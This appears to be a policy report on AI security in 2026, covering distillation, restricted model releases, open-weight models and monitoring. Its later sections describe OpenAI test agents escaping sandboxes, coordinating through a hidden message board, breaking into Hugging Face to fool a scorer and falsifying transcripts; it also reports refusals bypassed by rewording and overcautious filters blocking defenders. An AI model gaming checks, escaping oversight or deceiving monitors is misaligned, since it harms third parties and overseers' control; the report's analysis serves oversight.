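Identity checks make replacement accounts slower and more expensive to get. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because the resellers had abused these most often. Every extra check also puts off some genuine customers, who can go to a competitor with fewer checks. When many labs sell comparable models, no lab wants to be much stricter than the others, so a common minimum standard would help all of them.

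**Sharing indicators.** A lab can share signs of a campaign, such as the network addresses or payment details behind it. If a distiller splits 16 million requests among four labs, each sees only four million and may not recognise the pattern. The labs and the cloud companies that resell their models could see the whole campaign by combining their records. Anthropic already shares such signs, and other companies helped it identify some of the labs it named. The White House has promised to share what it knows and help companies coordinate, according to ASIS International. Of all the defences, this one most obviously depends on cooperation and gains the most from each additional lab that joins.

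**Hiding reasoning.** A lab can show customers only the answer, or the answer and a summary of the reasoning, and hide the model's full reasoning. This protects some of the best training data but not all of it. DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct its reasoning afterwards, and Moonshot tried something similar. When a model works as an agent, distillers can also learn from its actions, which the lab can't hide from a customer whose files the model is editing. Hiding the reasoning also makes the service less useful to honest customers who want to check the model's work. If even one lab shows the reasoning to attract business, distillers can use that lab's model instead.

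The three agencies advise labs to subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, so that the stolen training data is less useful. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that the labs would not tell the user. A lab can do this by itself and, unlike a ban, it doesn't alert the distiller. But it depends on the lab identifying distillers accurately. An honest customer flagged by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers, which could be serious for questions about medicine or engineering. The agencies also say that Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect, partly to catch such countermeasures.

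**Sanctions.** Only governments can impose these. Just Security proposes to start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed foreign companies. Financial sanctions on the people and resellers involved would follow, and finally a full block on dealings with the labs. The United States put Z.ai on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but listing alone did not keep it away from American models. By mid-2026 it had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, according to the agencies' account in Stan (2026), *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This is a poor test of sanctions that would end if a lab stopped distilling, because Z.ai could not have got off the list just by doing so.

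Stronger sanctions carry more risk, because China could cut off minerals that American industry needs and foreign cloud companies would have to choose sides. Fedasiuk wants the government to punish the fraud that labs use to get access, not distillation itself, because any paying customer can save a model's answers and train on them, and no law could reliably stop that.

Cooperation matters less where one model is clearly better than the others at something. Anthropic found that all three labs had targeted the skills that most set Claude apart. A distiller can't get those skills as well from a laxer competitor's model, so a lab's own detection still protects its strengths.

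Once near-frontier weights are public, none of these defences protects the open model's abilities. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train another model on its outputs, including the full probabilities it assigns to each token, and no provider can stop them by closing an account. The defences are then useful only for protecting abilities that closed models have and open ones lack.

### Guarding a file whose outputs are on sale

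RAND included distillation among its 38 ways to attack a model, but the most expensive protections at SL4 and SL5 do little against it. At six bytes a word, the 33 billion words in the earlier example come to about 200 gigabytes, one-fifteenth the size of a three-terabyte file of weights. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would let that much text through in 20 days. A lab would not apply such a limit to its public service, because customers pay for the text it sends out.

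Distillation also lets a competitor learn from each new model as it comes out, which is part of what makes lasting access to a lab so valuable to a spy. Even perfect security for the weights therefore can't preserve a lead for long if anyone can buy the model's answers. To keep an ability to itself, a lab has to keep the model off the market, or at least restrict who can use it, and give up the revenue.

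Weight security still matters, because distillation gives a competitor much less than theft does. A thief gets every ability the model has, including those nobody would think to ask about, without training a model. A thief can also take an unreleased model, which outsiders can't distil because it has no customers.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights also gets any ability the model has to write working exploits or instructions for making pathogens. Someone who distils the model through its public service gets few examples of either if the provider's filters block them. This might help explain why K3 was closer to the frontier in coding than in writing exploits, though the labs' commercial priorities explain that just as well.

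Distillation can also weaken safety training. A developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals, and Anthropic warns that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to retain its safeguards. The loss matters most when a company offers the new model only through its own service, because anyone can remove the refusals from a model whose weights are published.

Good defences against distillation make the weights more valuable to steal. Suppose that distillation shortens the lag from six months to four. If the labs stopped it completely, a thief who takes a model on its release day and needs two months to set it up would have four months of exclusive use instead of two. A competitor that can no longer buy the model's answers also has more reason to steal its weights, so a lab that gets better at protecting its outputs should expect more attempts at theft.

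Stolen weights would also be ideal for distillation. A thief with enough chips could query the model as often as they liked, read the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and train a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

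## Claude Mythos: what restricting access to the best model achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

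### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to search their own code and the open-source code they relied on, and to test their systems by attacking them.

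The model was a substantial advance in cyber capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which had been solved by any model before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part.

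Some of the flaws Mythos found early on had gone undetected through years of checking. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

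It is harder to tell how much of this needed Mythos. Epoch AI points out that the partners' reports don't necessarily show a huge jump in the ability to find flaws, since earlier models might have found many of the same ones. The researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos' findings with older Claude models and a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and workspace (Aspen Digital, 2026). Some of the gain probably came from large companies searching their code harder than they ever had, which they could have done with models already on sale.

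### More flaws than anyone could fix

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Many of these projects depend on volunteers. Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. The May figures below come from Openwall (2026), which copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come from the latest version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also counts flaws found by other Claude models.

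| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three flaws a day, so the backlog tripled. The true backlog may be smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and nobody had independently checked 3,225 of the reports before Anthropic sent them. Confirmed flaws were also waiting to be reported. Outside security firms had confirmed about 6,000, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers by that route.

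Critics doubted Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had patches and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's published lists in the autumn and could find only 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 92% as serious and the maintainers only 51%. Maintainers had also fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

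The record-keeping looks poor, but a shortage of people to write fixes explains most of the missing patches. Companies fixing their own code were far quicker. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Restricted access therefore helped most where the organisation with the model also owned the code and had engineers to fix it.

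### One model, two products

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing would add about 150 participants in over 15 countries, including many in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. A week later it moved from a closed list to a staged release, in which different groups of users get different versions of a model.

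Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 for existing Glasswing participants. Both run on the same underlying model. On Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those that appear to involve hacking, distillation, or most topics in biology and chemistry. Anthropic set the classifiers broadly enough that they also catch many harmless requests, and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the hacking restrictions for Mythos 5.

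A jailbreak is a way to get round such filters. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden help, though AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic thought some jailbreaks were inevitable and wanted to make them hard to develop and easy to spot. It therefore began keeping all customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, which some business customers disliked.

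### The letter of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

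Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify some software flaws despite its filters, and in one case write code that exploited a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), older and weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, but it named the models it had tried, so the government could check its claims.

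On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique over 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

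The order led to a somewhat stricter filter against a technique that added little to what free software could do. It also cut off the people defending power grids and banks from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. They probably still had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

After this episode, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first score depends on what other developers have published, so the same jailbreak becomes less serious as open models improve.

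### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules, can write privately to a company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular item, without first issuing a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia, but this doesn't readily explain why the letter also cut off Canadians.

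Letting people abroad use Fable was probably not an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on servers belonging to Anthropic or a partner, and only text crosses the border. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

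Under the rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a 2016 rule requires that the disclosure actually reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A Fable customer sees neither the weights nor the architecture.

The government's best reply is probably that the model could be distilled. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering finished software, by which an engineer can laboriously recover something like the source code. The rules on disclosure to foreigners expressly exclude finished software despite that possibility. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different argument, that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to build a controlled item. That might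 cover some answers, but the letter covered all of them, including recipes and spreadsheets.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. If remote access counts as an export, any closed lab could suddenly need licences for its foreign customers and some of its own researchers. (An abandoned 2025 rule had covered weights but not access.) Open-weight developers would be much less exposed, because the rules exempt widely published software, so the government would have its strongest powers over the models that are easiest to monitor and withdraw.

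### Did open models make the restriction pointless?

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the shutdown. Anyone the order had cut off from Fable could download it, and the US government could not recall it. Ten days later, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure.

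Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave the models vague instructions, told them the work was authorised, and let them work out the details. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests in total, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request. Uren thought an open model on the hacker's own computer could by then have done the same job. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that two security firms had rated GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

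This is good evidence about ordinary hacking, which didn't require Mythos, but much weaker evidence about the skills that had improved sharply in April. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at about 21% and Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. In AISI's runs of The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about half as far as Mythos Preview did on average.

In June the claim was wrong about the most dangerous skills, but it soon became true. GLM-5.3 let anyone build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic had forecast that this would take six to 12 months, and it happened less than four months after that forecast. GLM-5.3 was further behind on a broader hacking index, so some of what Mythos Preview could do may have stayed scarce for longer.

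OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model that also dates from April, had weakened the restriction even earlier because it was on public sale. With the outer filters off, it scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but got 71% on CAISI's other hacking test, where Mythos Preview got 66%. Criminals could therefore rent something close to Mythos if they could get past OpenAI's filters. Anthropic could have decided for itself how long to keep these skills scarce if it had been far ahead of everyone else, but with several labs close together, that depends on which company first releases a similar model and how well that company guards it.

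### What five months are good for

Restricting a model gives defenders a preparation window, the time between when they get an ability and when everyone gets it without controls. The window's value depends entirely on what defenders do during it.

Suppose the window lasts five months, or 150 days. Someone has to check each flaw and report it, which might take 30 days. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, though that presumably counts only the flaws that maintainers did patch. Users then have to install the patch. Aspen Digital gives 43 days as the median time to deal fully with a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers already use. These steps add up to 87 days, so a typical user is protected before the window closes only from flaws that defenders find in the first 63 days. A one-year window would be 2.4 times as long but would give defenders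 278 days of useful searching, 4.4 times as many.

Installing patches matters more once strong open models exist, because attackers can use those models to turn a published fix into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox. Aspen Digital cites a tracker showing that the first attack using a flaw now comes, on average, less than a day after the flaw becomes public. A fix that Apple or Microsoft made in May does little to protect a hospital that updates its computers only once a quarter.

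Other kinds of hardening don't depend on finding the right flaw. A company can require a second login step, separate its payroll system from its public website, keep good logs, or rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error. These measures keep working after the window closes, and they also help against human hackers. The work is slow and tedious, so a deadline helps. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged company boards to act within months, not years.

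Two developments suggest that defenders used the time. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. Epoch AI found a spike in the severe flaws disclosed by 21 major software organisations and projects, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it. But these organisations needed the least help. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations by June. It did not open a broader programme, with three levels of access for security professionals, until October.

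A longer list of trusted users would help more defenders, but each new user adds an account that someone could steal or abuse. Even so, Anthropic was probably too cautious about widening access, because the open-weight alternative was only months away. Z.ai's own restricted release of GLM-5.3 gave defenders only a few weeks, less than most companies' update cycles.

### Biology has no quick patch

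A software maker can write a fix once and send it to a billion devices within weeks. Responding to a new virus takes much longer, because developers have to design a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to everyone while the virus spreads. The first Covid vaccines took about a year, which was very fast for a vaccine, and most of the world waited longer to get them.

In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic therefore made Fable pass most biology questions to the older Opus 4.8, and planned to let a small number of researchers use Fable without the biology restrictions.

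Five months is far too short to prepare vaccines against threats nobody has identified yet, but it could be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A government could make these checks compulsory fairly quickly. Screening works the same way whether the buyer got the design from Fable, an open model or a textbook, so it remains useful after a model's weights are public.

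Screening has gaps. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, split an order between several companies, or use a sequence altered enough to escape the comparison. But it is something defenders can do within months. Other work, such as stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories, takes longer, and access to dangerous biological skills would have to stay restricted for years to allow time for it. No single lab can ensure that when others are close behind.

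### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The argument over restriction became public in July, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Well over 100 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. They included OpenAI, Google and Meta, and eight of Anthropic's eleven launch partners in Glasswing. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from free models, though the eight partners also had first-hand experience of restricted access.

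The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few can. They also think it is dangerous to depend on a handful of closed providers, whose models can fail or be breached without outsiders knowing.

In a reply that Anthropic published a few days later, Dario Amodei denies that the company has ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He thinks that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most fears an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, and such a government could keep its best model secret. He considers open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

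Where Amodei disagrees with the letter is on whether wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The opposite seems at least as likely to Amodei, especially in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials while the defence takes years. (If the materials really are that easy to get, screening DNA orders would help less too.)

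On hacking, the Glasswing figures support Amodei in the short run. Defenders lacked people to check and fix flaws, and another free model that finds flaws does little to relieve that shortage. An attacker needs only one flaw and doesn't have to fix anything. In the longer run the signatories could well be right, because each old flaw needs fixing only once, and developers can use the same models to check new code before releasing it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new open model therefore depends partly on how much of the backlog of flaws remains when the model is released.

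The signatories have the stronger argument about dependence. In June, one letter to one company cut off users worldwide from a defensive tool within hours, and Aspen Digital notes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to frontier models. Having several closed providers would help, but not much if they all answer to the same government. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the administration's request. A somewhat weaker open model running on a company's own machines is a sensible backup.

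Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation. The tests would have to be global and include China, which Amodei thinks might take part, at least to prevent biological weapons. Under such a system, a developer of open weights would have much less room for error, because it could not fix a published model the way Anthropic fixed Fable's filter.

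## The Hugging Face break-in: what monitoring covers when open models are available

Anthropic could fix Fable's filter because every request to Fable goes through servers that Anthropic or a partner controls. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer apply monitoring, filters and bans to every user, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. Many people still use open models through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers as closely as Anthropic does. Z.ai, for example, can monitor anyone who uses GLM-5.2 on its own service. But a user who wants to avoid monitoring can run the same model elsewhere.

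### What the host of a model can do

A host can read its customers' traffic, and a series of requests often reveals more than a single request. A student might ask about a flaw in some program, but would not ask forty questions about one company's network and then request a ransom note. The host can block the next answer, close the account and look for other accounts that share its payment details.

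When someone gets past a filter, the host also has a record of how it happened and can improve the filter for all its customers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Google and xAI can repair their models, but Z.ai can't do this for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

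Finally, the host can withdraw a model altogether. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with a model that it had never released.

### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model gets a program with a known flaw and has to build a working attack. The models ran as agents, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer that was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from a research model meant only for internal use. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

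The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that all the sandboxes shared. They used the service to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models.

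Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for the evaluator METR, with help from Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the attacker was instead a closed model running on OpenAI's own computers, and that OpenAI didn't know about the attack. OpenAI's security team noticed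 suspicious activity only on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their test so that they could trick it. Many of them had tasks that could not be done as set. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

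Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, and the attack did not raise their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and "risky", then added that it still had a goal to reach. Others read the message board and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. This makes the incident look less like a rebellion, but the agents still did the kind of damage to Hugging Face that companies normally expect from criminals, even though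 their aim was trivial.

The investigation had clear limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the questions and could remove non-public information from the report, though they say it removed nothing important without a note in the text. They could not run the main model themselves. Readers stressed these restrictions in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, and one argued that nobody should call the report independent. The findings on the agents' aims are based on about 1,300 transcripts and seem solid. But the investigation's scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the claims about what better monitoring would have achieved come from OpenAI alone.

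### Alerts that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. Staff repaired it, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and a new one appeared the next day.

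Monitoring had detected part of the problem weeks before the break-in, but nobody responded strongly enough. OpenAI also already ran monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about attacking outside systems. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform in the next incident. An earlier alert also helps only if someone stops the test, and the alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to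 stop it.

OpenAI's new rules address both problems. The company now monitors the reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, the monitoring covers any use with tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders now need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

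The company also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Withdrawing the research model took longer than expected, even though OpenAI controlled it. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked away. On 29 July they found another version still running.

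### A danger from inside the lab

Weight security is meant to prevent theft, but nobody stole the weights in this case. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and attacked other companies from there. Vetting staff or requiring two people to approve access to the weights would not have stopped them. A cap on outgoing data probably wouldn't have either, because it is designed to stop transfers of terabytes, and the commands for an attack take up very little space.

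RAND's highest security level includes a network with no internet connection, which would have blocked the agents' way out, although they might still have broken into other machines on that network. Isolation protects against both theft and escape, while many of the other measures for securing weights protect only against theft. A lab that judged its safety by how hard its weights were to steal would have missed the risk of escape.

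### When filters stop the defenders

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know quickly what the attacker had touched. It first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. A filter can't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

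The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left its systems. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack as well, but Hugging Face mentions it only for the analysis afterwards. The company advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

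The non-profit SaferAI found a similar contrast in its tests. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, and none of its biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability on these tasks, so a user who switched to it would lose fairly little ability.

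Opus 4.7's result is what Anthropic would want if the users were criminals. But an investigator reading a defender's logs sees the same commands the attacker used, and a model that reliably refuses to discuss them is of little use.

Overcautious filters are a problem in biology too. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, has written 542 test questions that range from harmless biology to topics it thinks should be restricted. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless questions in October and 57% in early November, perhaps because Anthropic had adjusted a filter. A host can make such corrections, but for weeks the model had refused most of the harmless questions in the test.

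Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the break-in by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). The developer Simon Willison likewise wrote on his weblog that the break-in is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates what defenders gain. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

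The incident supports Delangue on the narrower point that a company under attack needs a model that will analyze the evidence, and that an open model will do so. It doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has such a model. Hugging Face also has engineers whose job is to run large models, and most hospitals don't.

Hosts can check who their customers are so that they refuse fewer legitimate requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Registration works well for a security firm that tests software every day, but it is less useful to a company that hasn't registered when it discovers an intruder, or that doesn't want to send its passwords to another company during a break-in.

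### What watching customers is still worth

Someone who wants to misuse a strong model has to get past a host unless an open model is available to run themselves. As a rough example, if 1,000 people try to get help with hacking and hosts catch 80% of them, 200 get help when there is no open model.

If an open model six months behind is also available, and 300 of the 1,000 use it from the start, the hosts catch 560 of the other 700. If those 560 give up, 440 people still get help, more than twice as many as before, but 300 of them have only the open model. If all 560 switch to the open model after losing their accounts, all 1,000 people get help, and monitoring has only kept 860 of them from using the best model.

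The value of customer monitoring therefore depends on how many banned users give up and how much the newest models add to what open ones can do. Both factors probably still give monitoring some value. Some offenders are lazy or don't know how to run a large model, and a ban may be enough to stop them. The hacker in Addis Ababa used two closed models although open ones were available, but that case also shows how weak monitoring can be.

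Monitoring mostly just delays a skilled and patient user. Barry puts the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking, though that delay could matter a great deal after a large jump in ability. Such a user may also use a hosted model for some parts of a job and an open one for the rest. Simple tricks usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards even with its weights unaltered, but the same tricks all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, according to Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic.

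Hosts can also use traffic to see which kinds of attack people are attempting, warn the likely victims and pass evidence to the police. Anthropic uncovered the distillation campaigns partly from its traffic. But as careful attackers move to their own machines, hosts will increasingly see only the careless ones. Detected misuse could then fall because misuse had moved to machines that hosts cannot monitor, and a government that relied on the hosts' reports would underestimate the threat.

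Even without open models, having many closed labs weakens customer monitoring. A user banned by one company can open an account with another, and will tend to stay with whichever has the weakest filters. Sharing records between companies would help, as it does against distillation.

Companies that run open models for their staff or customers can add their own monitoring. Mistral, for instance, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. This protects an honest company from careless users, but a criminal running an open model has no reason to install it.

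### Watching a lab's own agents

OpenAI's agents could not avoid its monitoring by switching to another model, as its customers can. They ran on OpenAI's machines, on tasks it had set, and it could read their reasoning. Monitoring them did not intrude on customers' privacy, and a false alarm would not lose OpenAI any sales. The availability of open models doesn't change any of this. If a lab's strongest model starts attacking other companies, the harm to them is the same whether or not a weaker model can be downloaded. Monitoring inside labs is therefore as valuable when many labs are near the frontier and some publish their models as it is when only a few labs are near the frontier.

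Monitoring may matter more when many labs are near the frontier, because each additional lab needs it. Anthropic has reported that its agents also got out of their sandboxes to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. An organisation that downloads such a model and runs it as an agent would also need to monitor it, and many will not have a security team as large as OpenAI's.

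Good internal monitoring is difficult. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing to study less than a week of activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. One of these agents described a deceptive act by an OpenAI agent without making clear that the act was malicious. A commenter on LessWrong expects the problem to get worse, because an employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents will see only summaries, and the models that write them may describe the agents' behavior too favorably. Using a different company's model as the monitor might reduce that risk, though a lab may not want to give a competitor's model access to its research.

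Monitors also need accurate records. The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. These were small trials that a reader could easily spot, and OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its own monitors use. Outsiders would find it hard to fully reconcile the two accounts. A lab would be wise to keep its records where the agents can't reach them.

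OpenAI says its new controls came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research. A lab only weeks ahead of its rivals may be unwilling to accept such a delay. METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face break-in systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with outside researchers. If they also published the results, a lab could learn from a rival's break-in before it had one of its own.

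## OpenAI's gpt-oss release: safety tests that depend on what rivals have published

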